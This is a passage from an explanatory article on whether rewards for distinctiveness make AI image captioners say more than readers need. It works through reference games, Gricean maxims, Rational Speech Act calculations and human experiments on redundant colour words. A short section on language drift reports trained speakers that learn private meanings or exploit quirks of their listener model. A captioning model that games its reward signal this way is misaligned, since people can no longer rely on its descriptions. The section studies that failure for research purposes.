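# Do rewards for distinctiveness make AI descriptions overinformative?

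## Reference games, discriminative rewards and what counts as saying too much

A discriminative reward trains an AI system to describe one item out of several so that a listener, usually another AI model, can pick it out from the description. The system gets a higher reward when the listener succeeds. Developers have used such rewards mainly on image captioners, which write a sentence about a picture. The reward clearly favours descriptions that set one picture apart from others, but it is less clear whether it also pushes systems to say more than a reader needs.

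*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) gives several descriptions of one man in a photograph. A person wrote "pink shirt". One of the trained models wrote a full sentence that mentioned his pink shirt, his gray pants, his place on the far right and his left hand "raised to his chin". If other men are in view, "man" alone would be too vague, and the listener would have to guess. "Pink shirt" is sufficient as long as nobody else wears one. Every detail in the model's exhaustive description may be true, but a listener could probably find him from "pink shirt" alone.

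### The game and the reward

Researchers study this choice with a reference game. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a version in which the speaker sees two pictures, a target and a distractor, and knows which is which. The listener sees the same two pictures without knowing which is the target, reads the speaker's message and picks one. A correct pick earns a reward of 1, and a wrong pick earns −1. The target and distractors together make up the contrast set.

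Before training any models, the team tested the game on people. Speakers could only send one of the target picture's existing captions. When they could not see the distractor and sent a caption at random, listeners found the target in 81% of the difficult rounds. When they could see the distractor and chose a caption to suit, listeners found it in 97%. These numbers are rough because each condition had only 50 rounds. Speakers could not add to the captions, so the improvement came from choosing better ones.

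Contrast sets differ greatly between experiments. Lazaridou and her co-authors used one distractor. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues used 99 in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), and Dutta and Dukkipati used 1,249 in *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025). In Wright and Suhr's work, the listener points to a spot in a photograph, and the alternatives are everything else in that photograph. A detail that is unnecessary with one distractor can be essential with a thousand, so counting surplus words requires knowing the contrast set.

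Training a captioner with a reference game requires a listener model and a way to connect the two. The captioner generates a caption word by word, assigning a probability to each possible next word. Ordinary training teaches it to imitate people by adjusting these probabilities to make human-written captions more likely. Reinforcement learning instead gives a reward to each caption the model generates and adjusts the probabilities to make captions with higher rewards more likely.

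The loop that Dessì and colleagues built is a plain example:

1. The captioner writes a caption for the target picture.
2. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, compares the caption with the target and with the 99 distractors. CLIP learned to do this from 400 million pairs of images and texts, and it stays frozen throughout.
3. The program converts the 100 scores into probabilities and rewards the captioner according to the target's share (the next section gives the formula).
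4. An algorithm called REINFORCE makes captions that beat the running average of past rewards more probable and the others less so.

REINFORCE is needed because a caption is a string of separate words. The usual training method traces small changes in a neural network's output back to small changes in its settings, but a choice between "red" and "blue" can't change by a small amount.

Rewards of this kind can be hard or soft. Dutta and Dukkipati start with a hard reward, which is 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise, and then replace it with a soft one, the probability that the listener gives to the target. This change could matter a good deal for overinformativeness. If the listener always picks its top candidate, further detail adds nothing to the hard reward once the pick is right. Under the soft reward, a detail that moves the listener from 80% to 90% confidence still raises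 the reward. Neither form penalizes length. Both teams capped the length of descriptions, at 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Dessì and colleagues and 32 for Dutta and Dukkipati, and those caps also limit how much excess detail either experiment could reveal.

A speaker trained with a listener model in place of a human reader can learn descriptions that work for the model but no longer carry their ordinary meaning for people. Researchers call this language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found it when they trained language agents on an external reward without constraints. Sometimes the grammar collapses, and sometimes a word changes its meaning, as when a speaker that Lazaridou and colleagues trained used "tree" for the ground. The subtlest case they report is the message "Mike has a hat", which was fluent English and true of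 both pictures. People had to guess which picture was meant, but the listener model, which had learned alongside the speaker, picked correctly, presumably because the message had acquired a private meaning such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

Using a fixed listener largely prevents drift in meaning, according to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), though a speaker can still exploit statistical oddities in the listener's behaviour. Even then, the speaker's habits may not transfer to other listeners. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) describes speakers that still succeeded with their training listener in new games but failed with a listener trained separately. So a phrase that helps the listener model may seem redundant to a person or not help them at all.

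### Why developers wanted it

The original complaint about captioning systems was that their captions contained too little information. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows a conventional system producing "A vase with flowers sitting on a table" for two clearly different photographs. Human captions mentioned lemons in one vase and an outdoor table in the other picture. About half of the captions from such systems were exact copies of sentences in the training set. This is unsurprising for systems trained to imitate human captions, because a stock sentence that fits many pictures is a safe choice for each of them, and the training objective doesn't prevent the system from giving two pictures the same caption.

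Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, named the missing property discriminability, meaning that one can tell two images apart given the caption for one of them. Another problem is that captions scraped from the web often make sense only on their original page. In an example from Dessì and colleagues, a captioner trained on such text reproduced the phrase "digital art selected for the #". After discriminative training, the caption for the same picture was "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

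*Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention* (2025) finds that captioners still give generic sentences to similar images. Its example is a visually impaired person at a crossing, for whom the colour of the traffic light is the detail that matters. It also warns that putting too much weight on retrieving the right image can make a model repeat distinctive words. The reward is also practical because it needs images but no human captions. Dutta and Dukkipati turned to it because developers had already used up the existing labelled data.

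However, many current systems are too wordy to begin with. Before any reward was applied, the vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) that Wright and Suhr started with used an average of 15.4 words to pick out an object, where people used 3.4. Developers who now apply a remedy for vagueness may be applying it to a model that already says too much.

### What counts as saying too much

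The standard account of how much to say comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity and lists maxims that participants expect each other to follow. Two concern quantity. The first is to make a contribution "as informative as is required" for the current purposes of the exchange. The second is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice's analogy is a man mending a car who needs four screws and expects his helper to hand him four, "rather than two or six".

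Grice had doubts about the second maxim. He considered the objection that a speaker who says too much merely wastes time and breaks no rule of cooperation. He replied that surplus information can raise side issues, and that hearers may look for a point in it that is not there. He also suspected that another maxim, "Be relevant", already rules out surplus information. He put a third, "Be brief", under a separate heading because it governs how people say things rather than what they say.

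Linguists have argued ever since over whether these are separate demands. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, reviews attempts to merge them, including Laurence Horn's proposal to combine the second quantity maxim, relevance and manner into one principle. Schwellenbach attributes part of the confusion to Grice's phrase "as is required", which implicitly brings relevance into the definition of quantity, and argues for keeping informativeness, relevance and clarity separate. That seems right for judging AI descriptions, because a description can fail on any one of them while passing the others.

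In *When redundancy is useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) describe three pins: a big blue one, a big red one and a small blue one. "The small pin" is enough to identify the third. "The small blue pin" is overinformative because it includes a true detail that the listener doesn't need to identify the pin. Calling a description overinformative doesn't settle whether the extra detail is a nuisance. People routinely add such colour words, and Degen and colleagues argue that they often help the listener.

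Whether a word is surplus depends on what else is there. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) define the specificity of a description by how well it picks out the target from a contrast set, using "red chair" and "small red chair" as their example. The second phrase can never fit more things than the first, but it sometimes fits just as many. Suppose a small red chair is in a room with a small blue chair and a large blue one. "Red chair" is enough to identify it, so "small" is surplus. If the other two chairs are instead a large red one and a small blue one, "red chair" fits two of the three, and "small" is needed to tell them apart.

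| Description | Chairs it fits in room A | Chairs it fits in room B |
|---|---|---|
| "chair" | 3 | 3 |
| "red chair" | 1 | 2 |
| "small red chair" | 1 | 1 |

In room A, "small" rules out nothing that "red" had not ruled out already. In room B the listener cannot do without it.

A description can also be longer without being more informative. One photograph used by Kapur and colleagues has the human caption "There are three girls playing a video game together." They had a language model pad this into a sentence beginning "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls", and write a composite of five people's captions, which adds that the girls are young, sit side by side and play on a Nintendo Wii with wheels. Both new versions are longer, but only the composite excludes more pictures. The padding is merely verbose, because it would rule out no further alternatives however large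 the contrast set was, whereas "small" in room A would become useful if someone added a large red chair.

They then used CLIP to score how well captions of all three kinds matched each of 5,000 photographs. On average, the right photograph ranked 27th with the original captions, 12th with the composites and 34th with the padded versions. (The padded versions may do slightly worse than the originals because the originals were probably in CLIP's training data.) Word count alone is therefore poor evidence of excess information.

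Specificity also doesn't account for what the listener cares about, as Kapur and colleagues acknowledge. Mentioning a red-roofed house in the background may identify a picture better than mentioning the person with a hat in front, and so score higher, even if the reader wanted to know about the person. Conversely, in the crossing example, if only one picture in the set contains a traffic light, its colour is unnecessary for identification, but it is the one thing the pedestrian has to know. A detail that is overinformative in the game can therefore be necessary elsewhere, because Grice's "required" refers to the purpose of the exchange, and people seldom want a description only to pick a picture from a set.

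### The hypothesis

The claim under test is that discriminative rewards make models say more than a cooperative speaker would, and that the extra content burdens the reader.

For the first part, strong evidence would be that a model's descriptions contain more unneeded detail after training than before it, and more than people give for the same target in the same contrast set. The comparison with the earlier model is needed because detail it already included before training can't be attributed to the reward. The comparison with people is needed because they readily say "the small blue pin" when fewer words would do, so the shortest sufficient description is too strict a standard for cooperation. It would count against the hypothesis if trained models replaced vague words with distinguishing ones at about the same length, or if their descriptions grew longer only where similar distractors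 made the extra detail necessary.

Testing the second part requires human readers. Slower or less accurate choices would support it, and so would readers looking for a point in a detail that has none. If readers chose faster or more accurately, the detail would be useful redundancy, and the model could be overinformative under a literal reading of Grice's maxim but guide readers better as a result. Experiments that give the descriptions only to a listener model can help test the first part but hardly the second, since a CLIP score doesn't measure the time or patience a reader needs.

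## What the Rational Speech Act model predicts when only identification is rewarded

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012, gives a mathematical account of how much a cooperative speaker says, which is needed to judge whether an AI system says more. It describes a speaker who weighs how well an utterance would guide a listener against the effort of producing it. A discriminative reward covers only how well the utterance guides the listener, so the model can be used to predict what should happen when effort is ignored.

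### The speaker and the reward

The model begins with an imaginary literal listener, who hears an utterance $u$ and divides belief among the objects in view according to how well the words fit each one. In the notation of Degen and colleagues, $\mathcal{L}(u,o)$ is the fit between utterance $u$ and object $o$, and the listener's probability for $o$ is

$$P_L(o \mid u) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(u,o)}{\sum_{o'} \mathcal{L}(u,o')}$$

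In the simplest version, the fit is 1 if the utterance is true of the object and 0 otherwise. If two of three pins are blue, "blue" gives each blue pin a probability of one half.

The speaker wants the listener to pick the target $t$, and the utility of an utterance is

$$U(u,t) = \beta_i \ln P_L(t \mid u) - \beta_c\, c(u)$$

The logarithm measures informativeness. It is zero when the listener is certain of the target and falls by 0.69 each time the probability the listener assigns to the target halves. The utterance cost $c(u)$ could be the number of words. The weights $\beta_i$ and $\beta_c$ set how much informativeness and cost matter.

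The speaker chooses each utterance $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{U(u,t)}$, so the best utterance is the most likely choice but not a certain one. An utterance whose utility is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one whose utility is three points higher is about 20 times as likely. As $\beta_i$ grows, the speaker comes closer to always choosing the most informative utterance.

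The reward that Dessì and colleagues gave their captioner is

$$R = \ln \frac{e^{m(u,t)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{m(u,o')}}$$

where $m(u,o)$ is CLIP's matching score for caption $u$ and picture $o$, and the sum runs over the target and its 99 distractors. The fraction is the listener model's probability for the target. The reward is therefore $\ln P_L(t \mid u)$, which is the informativeness term of the RSA utility with nothing subtracted for length.

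*NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), a framework in which neural agents learn to name colours, also uses the log of the listener's probability for the target as the reward. Its speaker sends a single word, so it could only be overinformative by choosing a narrower colour term than it needs. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) restores the missing cost term as a count of words. When the researchers trained speakers on that cost alone, listeners rarely found the target. The RSA utility also predicts this, because when $\beta_i$ is zero the lowest-cost utterance has the highest utility, whatever it means.

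The parallel between the reward and the RSA speaker is inexact because an RSA speaker sees the distractors before speaking, whereas the captioner that Dessì and colleagues trained sees only the target. The program draws the distractors at random, so the captioner has to write a caption that works across whatever sets come up. Suppose a detail is unnecessary in 19 sets out of 20, and in the twentieth it raises the listener's probability from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.69 in log probability. The average gain over the 20 sets is about 0.035. With no penalty for extra words, that is enough to favour mentioning the detail every time. Anyone judging the sets one by one would find the caption overinformative in 19 of them, although a cooperative person who couldn't see the alternatives might well include the detail too.

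Training also maximizes the average reward instead of making each caption's probability proportional to $e^{U}$. Fully maximizing the reward would put all the probability on the single best caption, as an RSA speaker with a very large $\beta_i$ would, but real training stops well before that point.

### Three pins

The three pins from the previous section (a big blue one, a big red one and the small blue target) illustrate the speaker rule. With yes-or-no meanings, "small" is true only of the target, so the literal listener picks it with probability 1. "Small blue" also gives probability 1. The logarithm of that probability is zero in both cases, so a speaker with no utterance cost is equally likely to choose either, and a captioner would earn the same reward for both. If the extra word added any utterance cost, the speaker would be more likely to choose "small".

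Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2020), in *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning*, found the same tie in a captioner built on RSA. When only colour and shape mattered, it would treat "A red square" and "A small red square" as equally good captions, so they had to add a term to discourage the longer one. With yes-or-no meanings, then, a discriminative reward neither encourages nor discourages surplus detail.

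Degen and colleagues replace yes-or-no meanings with graded ones. In their example, a size word fits an object of the right size to degree 0.8 and one of the wrong size to degree 0.2. Colour words are more reliable, at 0.99 and 0.01. One reason for the difference is that whether something counts as small depends on what it is compared with, which is much less true of blue. The fit of a two-word phrase is the product of the fits of its words:

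| Pin | "small" | "small blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue (target) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 |
| Big blue | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 |
| Big red | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |

"Small" no longer singles out the target, because it still fits the two big pins a little. Adding "blue" nearly rules out the red one. According to the published figures, the listener finds the target with probability 0.48 after "small" and 0.50 after "small blue". With an informativeness weight of 30 and no cost, the speaker says "small blue" 79% of the time and "small" 21%. The 79% is a fit to existing data rather than a prediction, since Degen and colleagues chose the values 0.8 and 0.99 because they came closest to an earlier experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, in which people added an unneeded colour word 79% of the time and an unneeded size word 7% of the time.

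The published probabilities don't follow from the listener equation as printed. Dividing 0.8 by the sum of its column gives 0.67, and dividing 0.792 by the sum of its column gives 0.80. Getting 0.48 and 0.50 requires exponentiating first, which means replacing each fit $x$ with $e^x$. For "small", that turns 0.8 into 2.23 and each 0.2 into 1.22, and 2.23 divided by the new total of 4.67 is 0.48. According to Linglib, a library of formalised linguistic models on co-author Robert Hawkins's website, the discrepancy comes from a convention of WebPPL, the programming language in which the team built its models. The exponentiated version is also closer to the reward used by Dessì and colleagues, which exponentiates CLIP's scores in the same way.

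In the exponentiated version, adding "blue" raises the log probability by 0.0447. Under the speaker rule, multiplying this by the weight of 30 gives a break-even cost of 1.34 units of utility per word. Above that cost, the speaker is more likely to say "small" than "small blue". At a cost of 1 per word, the speaker still says "small blue" about 58% of the time, and at a cost of 2, about 34%.

| Word meanings | Listener's probability after "small" | After "small blue" | Speaker says "small blue" (weight 30, no cost) | Break-even cost of the extra word |
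|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| Graded, exponentiated (published figures) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 79% | 1.34 |
| Graded, plain normalisation | 0.67 | 0.80 | 99.6% | 5.41 |

Linglib's statement that both graded versions rank the utterances in the same order is true of the two phrases competing for the small blue pin but false for the big red pin, which "red" is enough to identify. With exponentiation, the listener finds the big red pin with probability 0.57 after "red" and 0.52 after "big red", and the speaker adds "big" only 7% of the time. With plain normalisation, the probabilities are 0.980 and 0.988, and the speaker would add "big" about 56% of the time. Only the exponentiated version reproduces both of van Gompel's figures without a cost term.

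This is because a true extra word never lowers the target's share of the listener's probability under plain normalisation. It multiplies the target's fit by at least as much as any distractor's. Under exponentiation, an extra word can lower that share, because it shrinks all the fits towards zero, where $e^x$ is close to 1, and so makes the listener's probabilities more even. The exponentiated version therefore slightly penalises words that rule out little, even when the utterance cost is zero.

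*Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions* (Waldon and Degen, 2021) combined graded meanings with a speaker that chooses one word at a time, as captioners do, rather than a whole phrase at once. The modelled speaker still preferred redundant colour over redundant size.

### When an extra word pays

For an RSA speaker, an extra word is worth including if

$$\beta_i \times (\text{rise in } \ln P_L) > \beta_c \times (\text{cost of the word})$$

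The left side can be positive only if the shorter description leaves the listener somewhat uncertain. In the pin example, the uncertainty comes from vague words. It can also come from mishearing or misreading. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) builds on work by Bergen and Goodman in which a speaker weighs the effort of a fuller utterance against the risk that the listener will misrecover a shorter one. For a trained captioner, only the listener model's uncertainty matters. If CLIP is poor at judging size, a captioner will gain from adding a colour word, even when any person would have found the picture from the size word alone.

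The distractors matter as well. They have to resemble the target closely enough to stay in contention after the shorter description, but they also have to differ in the property that the extra word names. Using the exponentiated version, a weight of 30 and no cost, one can vary the colours and number of the big pins and leave everything else alone:

| Distractors (all big) | Probability after "small" | After "small blue" | Speaker says "small blue" |
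|---|---|---|---|
| Two blue | 0.477 | 0.475 | 48% |
| One blue, one red | 0.477 | 0.499 | 79% |
| One blue, three red | 0.313 | 0.343 | 94% |

"Small" is literally sufficient in all three scenes. Degen and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simulations, where redundant colour words became more common as more of the distractors differed from the target in colour. So extra detail should be more common in a large and varied contrast set, even when it is literally unnecessary.

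The more strongly the speaker optimises, the more a small advantage affects its choice of words. In the original pin example, "blue" raises the listener's chance of success by only two percentage points. At an optimisation weight of 1, the speaker barely prefers "small blue" to "small". At 30 the preference is about four to one, and at 100 it is nearly ninety to one. Long training on a discriminative reward could likewise turn a difference too small for any reader to notice into a fixed pattern of wording.

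The last condition is that the model has no cost for words. The speaker then includes any detail that raises the log probability, however slightly. With a cost, the rise would have to exceed a threshold, so the speaker would drop details that help only a little.

Under these conditions, the model predicts surplus detail but not padding. A phrase such as "in the current situation" rules out nothing, so it doesn't raise the reward, and in the exponentiated version it might lower it slightly. But because the reward doesn't penalize extra words, it does little to remove padding that a captioner already produces.

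### Saturation

A log probability can't rise above zero, so further detail can add at most $-\ln P_L$ to the reward. That limit is 0.69 when $P_L$ is 0.5, 0.105 when it is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Even a vivid extra detail therefore adds almost nothing once the listener model gives the target a probability near 1. The slope of the reward also falls as $P_L$ rises, because raising the target's matching score by a small amount $\delta$ raises the reward by about $(1-P_L)\,\delta$.

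When words have a cost, a speaker should stop adding them at a definite point. If the informativeness weight is 30 and each word costs 1, no further word can add more than it costs once the probability of identifying the target passes $e^{-1/30}$, or about 0.967. Without a cost, the speaker has no such stopping point, but the remaining gains soon become very small. REINFORCE estimates which captions to favour from noisy samples, so gains that small could easily be lost in the noise. This saturation should therefore limit overinformativeness when the distractors are easy to rule out, as 99 photographs drawn at random probably are. A short phrase would often be enough to tell a vase of lemons from all of them. Dessì and colleagues also tried a variant with five or ten distractors that looked like the target, which should delay saturation.

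This protection depends on how widely the listener's scores are spread. In the exponentiated pin example, fits run only from 0 to 1. Even a perfect description, with a fit of 1 for the target and 0 for both distractors, would give the target a probability of only $e/(e+2)$, or 0.58, so the log probability never gets near zero.

The same thing could happen with CLIP. Dessì and colleagues define the matching score as a dot product, a sum of products of the numbers that represent the caption and the picture, and don't mention rescaling it. If the scores could only range from −1 to 1, the target's probability $P_L$ among 100 candidates could not exceed about 7%. The slope $(1-P_L)$ would then never fall below 0.93, and a detail that raised the target's score would increase the reward nearly as much at the end of a caption as at the beginning.

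Multiplying the scores by 100 would change this. Suppose the target's score is 0.1 higher than every distractor's. Its probability is then 1.1% without the multiplier and 99.6% with it. The target ranks first either way, so retrieval accuracy would be the same, but only without the multiplier could the captioner still gain much from adding detail. The multiplier could therefore have a large effect on how much a captioner learns to say.

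The scaling does not affect a hard reward, which depends only on the ranking. Dessì and colleagues found a retrieval accuracy of 86.2% with the soft reward and 85.3% with the hard one. The soft reward's additional pressure for confidence improved accuracy only slightly, so developers worried about surplus detail might not lose much by using the hard reward.

### The starting model as a hidden cost

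Developers often combine a reward with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, shows that this makes the trained model equivalent to a kind of RSA speaker. Nguyen's subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of people's ratings, but the mathematics applies to any reward. Training maximises the average of

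$$R(u) - k \ln \frac{S(u)}{S_0(u)}$$

where $S_0(u)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to utterance $u$, $S(u)$ is the probability after training and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

$$S(u) \propto S_0(u)\, e^{R(u)/k}$$

With a discriminative reward, $R(u)$ is $\ln P_L(t \mid u)$, and the exponent of the whole expression becomes

$$\frac{1}{k} \ln P_L(t \mid u) - \big(-\ln S_0(u)\big)$$

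This is again the RSA utility, with an informativeness weight of $1/k$ and an utterance cost of $-\ln S_0(u)$, which is high for anything the starting model would seldom write. *CRAFT* (2026) restates the result and extends it to groups of agents that each have part of the information. Nie and colleagues used the same cost without retraining their captioner. They combined the starting model's probabilities with a listener's as the captioner wrote.

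So training can still penalise some descriptions even when the reward has no explicit cost term. In the pin example with a weight of 30, the advantage of "small blue" disappears if the starting model is more than 3.8 times as likely to write "small" as "small blue". A stronger penalty lowers the weight and keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. At a weight of 10, a ratio of about 1.6 is enough to remove the advantage.

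However, this penalizes unusual wording, not length. A captioner trained on short human captions will give a low probability to a string of extra details, so staying close to it will tend to keep descriptions short. The model that Wright and Suhr started with was already much wordier than people. For a model like that, "pink shirt" may be the unusual wording, and a penalty for departing from the starting model would tend to keep its sentences long. The same rewards and penalties could therefore produce terse descriptions from one model and wordy ones from another.

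Dessì and colleagues mention no such penalty, but other features of their training probably kept the captioner near its starting point. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was only one ten-millionth, and they trained for a limited number of steps. Training also rewarded only captions that the captioner generated, so wording that the starting model never used was unlikely to become common. The team saw no repetition or broken grammar and attributes this to starting from models that already wrote fluently.

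Nguyen also points out that the reward function in reinforcement learning from human feedback predicts how well an utterance conveys the intended meaning, but not what else a listener might take it to mean. A discriminative reward does better in one respect, since it compares the target with other pictures, but it depends only on which picture the listener will choose. If a caption mentions a man's raised hand and the reader wonders why, as Grice feared hearers would, the reward doesn't change.

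### People also seem to pay almost nothing for an extra adjective

When Degen and colleagues fitted the RSA model to human descriptions, the cost term was close to zero. The lack of a cost term may therefore not be why trained captioners say more than people, although this account would predict that it is.

The model's five free parameters were estimated together from 2,076 descriptions in a reference game where either size or colour was enough to identify the target. The informativeness weight was 31.4. The cost parameters were 0.02 for mentioning size and 0.03 for mentioning colour, with plausible ranges reaching no higher than 0.26 and 0.45. With these values, the model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with people's choices across conditions. In a second experiment, with objects such as yellow and blue bananas, a version of the model with no cost fitted better than versions with costs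 for mentioning colour or for long and rare words.

The RSA model that best fits human speakers in these games is therefore very close to the reward that Dessì and colleagues used. The lack of a cost term in a reward doesn't show that it will make a model give more information than people do.

Length did clearly matter in a third experiment, where people chose between nouns such as "dalmatian" and "dog". The fitted cost of going from the shortest term to the longest was 2.69, against an informativeness weight of 19.8, so the longest term is worth using only if it makes the listener at least about 1.15 times as likely to pick the right object. Linglib suggests that the cost of adjectives is hard to detect because an extra colour word helps the listener more than a narrower noun does, and so stays worth using over a wider range of costs. This seems doubtful, because Degen and colleagues allowed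 the adjective cost weights to range from 0 to 40, and the data narrowed that range to less than half a unit.

The details of the adjective experiment suggest a different explanation. All the objects in a display were of the same type, so the noun didn't help identify the target, and people left it out 72% of the time. They left out words like "the" 89% of the time. A typical message was "purple" or "big blue". So speakers did economise, by dropping words that didn't help distinguish the objects. The fitted costs cover only mentions of size and colour, so they don't capture this saving.

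The fitted cost of zero also depends on how the model handles word meanings. The fitted values make sense only with exponentiation, which predicts that people will say "big red" for the big red pin 12% of the time. Plain normalisation with the same values predicts about 93%, far too high given that people seldom add an unneeded size word. But exponentiation itself penalises unhelpful words. If all three pins were blue, the fitted speaker would say "small blue" only 24% of the time, while a speaker indifferent to the extra word would say it half the time. So the fitted cost covers only the penalty on extra words beyond what exponentiation already imposes. A captioner faces the same penalty only if its listener model also penalises words that don't help.

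The range of available utterances is different too. The fitted speaker could mention only size, colour or both. A captioner with room for 40 tokens can also describe clothing, posture, background and lighting, and without an utterance cost, each detail needs to improve identification only slightly to be worth including. An utterance cost of zero that fits people choosing between one adjective and two may not accurately predict what they would do with room for 40 tokens.

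Finally, the listener in the fitted model is unrealistic. With the fitted values, it would choose the small blue pin less than half the time after hearing "small", whereas the human listeners in the experiment chose the wrong object in only 33 of 2,177 trials. Degen and colleagues call the literal listener a "dummy component" of the theory, and they leave open whether people add colour words to help the listener or because such words come easily to the speaker. In discriminative training, by contrast, the listener model determines the reward, so its uncertainty directly affects what the captioner learns. If the reward had been based on the human players' success rate, the speaker would have gained very little by saying more, since the log of a 98.5% chance is already within 0.02 of zero, the maximum.

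## When people mention more than identification requires

People describing an object often mention its colour when the listener doesn't need it to identify the object, but they rarely do the same with size. The psycholinguist Thomas Pechmann reported this asymmetry in 1989, and many experiments have found it since. It matters for judging AI descriptions because a model could add as much unneeded detail as people do, but of kinds that people usually leave out, such as size.

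### Colour, size and the surrounding objects

The rates in the previous section, 79% for unneeded colour words and 7% for unneeded size words, come from *Conceptualization in reference production* (2019). Van Gompel and colleagues had participants describe target objects to another participant. In one experiment, size, colour or both distinguished the target from the other objects, so a speaker might say "small candle", "gray candle" or "small gray candle". Two further experiments added the object's type and the border around it.

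The preference for colour may be weaker outside the laboratory. Viethen, van Vessem and colleagues point out in *Color in Reference Production* that most of the evidence comes from displays whose colours differed as much as possible and had basic names. Speakers might be less likely to add a colour that is hard to name or similar to the colours around it.

How often people add a colour also depends on the other objects in view. Ruud Koolen, Martijn Goudbeek and Emiel Krahmer showed this in 2013 with pictures of furniture. In one experiment, the type of furniture was enough to identify the target, and in another, speakers needed both type and size. Colour was never necessary, but speakers mentioned it more often when the objects differed in more ways. Degen and colleagues quote two conflicting sets of rates, but in both, speakers added colour at least twice as often in the varied scenes.

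Degen and colleagues then varied the distractors more systematically. In their online experiment, 58 pairs of people completed a 72-round game. Another seven pairs left early, but the analysis includes the rounds they played. Both players saw the same objects in different positions, so the speaker couldn't identify the target by saying "the one on the left". Only the speaker's screen marked the target. Both players could type freely in a chat box, and the listener could click on an object once the speaker had sent a message. Both then found out whether the choice was right.

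Half of the rounds were fillers. In the other 36, all the objects were of the same type, such as pins, and came in two sizes and two colours. Size alone identified the target in 18 of these rounds, and colour alone in the other 18. There were two, three or four distractors, and the experimenters varied how many of them matched the target on the property that wasn't needed to identify it. For example, a small blue target might appear with four big pins, of which one, two, three or all four were blue.

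The team fitted the RSA model to the 2,076 messages from these rounds. In a separate analysis of the same messages, the odds of adding an unneeded colour were about 34 times the odds of adding an unneeded size. The odds are the chance that a speaker adds the unneeded word divided by the chance that the speaker leaves it out. The rates from van Gompel and colleagues give a ratio of about 50, so the two experiments agree fairly well.

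The distractors also had a large effect. When half of them differed from the target in colour, the odds of adding an unneeded colour word were about 18 times as high as when none did. The corresponding change in size raised the odds of adding an unneeded size word about sixfold, but speakers still rarely added one because the starting odds were so low. Degen and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration that variation affects the use of unneeded size words.

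The evidence that scene variation matters more for colour than for size is weaker. When the team repeated the analysis and allowed the effects of the conditions to differ between speakers and between objects, the 95% interval for that difference just included zero. The main effects of colour over size and of scene variation remained.

Similar effects occur in more realistic scenes. *The impact of bottom-up and top-down saliency cues on reference production* (Koolen, Krahmer and Swerts, 2013) found that speakers added colour to their descriptions more often when a scene was cluttered, but the distance between the target and the distractors made no difference. *How distractor objects trigger referential overspecification* (2016), by the same researchers, found the effect of clutter again, and found that the type and colour of the distractors also mattered.

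### Blue bananas and yellow bananas

Speakers also consider what the listener would expect an object to look like. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, asked 40 people to rate from 0 to 100 how typical certain colours were of certain foods. A red tomato scored 97, a yellow apple 58 and a blue pepper 2. Other participants, all Dutch speakers, then described 42 such objects so that the experimenter could find each one in a booklet.

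Each display contained six objects of different types, so a phrase like "the tomato" was always enough to identify the target. Each display also had three colours, with two objects in each, so naming the target's colour would have ruled out four of the five distractors whether the colour was normal or bizarre. The team also used a computer program to check that the oddly coloured targets weren't more visually conspicuous than the others.

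Speakers nevertheless mentioned colour far more often when it was unusual. Across the 42 targets, the correlation between the typicality score and the proportion of descriptions that included colour was −0.86. That proportion ranged from almost zero for some normally coloured objects to almost 100% for some oddly coloured ones.

A second experiment, with 31 speakers and real listeners, added objects with more distinctive shapes, such as lobsters. Speakers mentioned the colour of 75.3% of the oddly coloured targets and 14.3% of the normally coloured ones. The gap was somewhat smaller for objects with distinctive shapes, probably because people rely less on colour to recognise a lobster than to recognise a lemon.

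Degen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in their chat game, using seven foods in three colours each. This time, some displays contained a second object of the same type as the target, so speakers needed to mention the colour. Separate participants had rated how typical each object was of its name. On a scale from 0 to 1, a yellow banana scored 0.98 as a "banana", a brown one 0.66 and a blue one 0.42. The published analysis implies that the odds of mentioning colour were about ten times as high for the blue banana as for the yellow one.

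Whether the listener needed the colour had a much larger effect, raising the odds of mentioning it about 260-fold. Even so, speakers sometimes left out a colour that was needed, writing just "banana" for a yellow banana when there was another banana in the display, presumably trusting the listener to choose the most typical one. They always gave the colour when the target was a blue banana and another banana was in view.

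### Making colour and material equally easy to tell apart

People might mention colour so often simply because it is easy to see. Kursat and Degen (2021) argued that this explains why people mention colour more than material, since people take longer to find an object by its material. A proper test requires making another property as easy to tell apart as colour. Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica (2025) did this in *Perceptual Discriminability Drives Overinformative Reference, But Colour Information is Special* by letting people hear the material.

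Their participants imagined working in quality control at a baseball bat factory. Three bats fell one after another, and each made a wooden or metallic sound as it landed. After all three had disappeared, an X marked the target's position, and the participant described the target for an imaginary co-worker. This co-worker was supposedly as good at finding bats by material as by colour. Either colour or material alone was always enough to identify the target.

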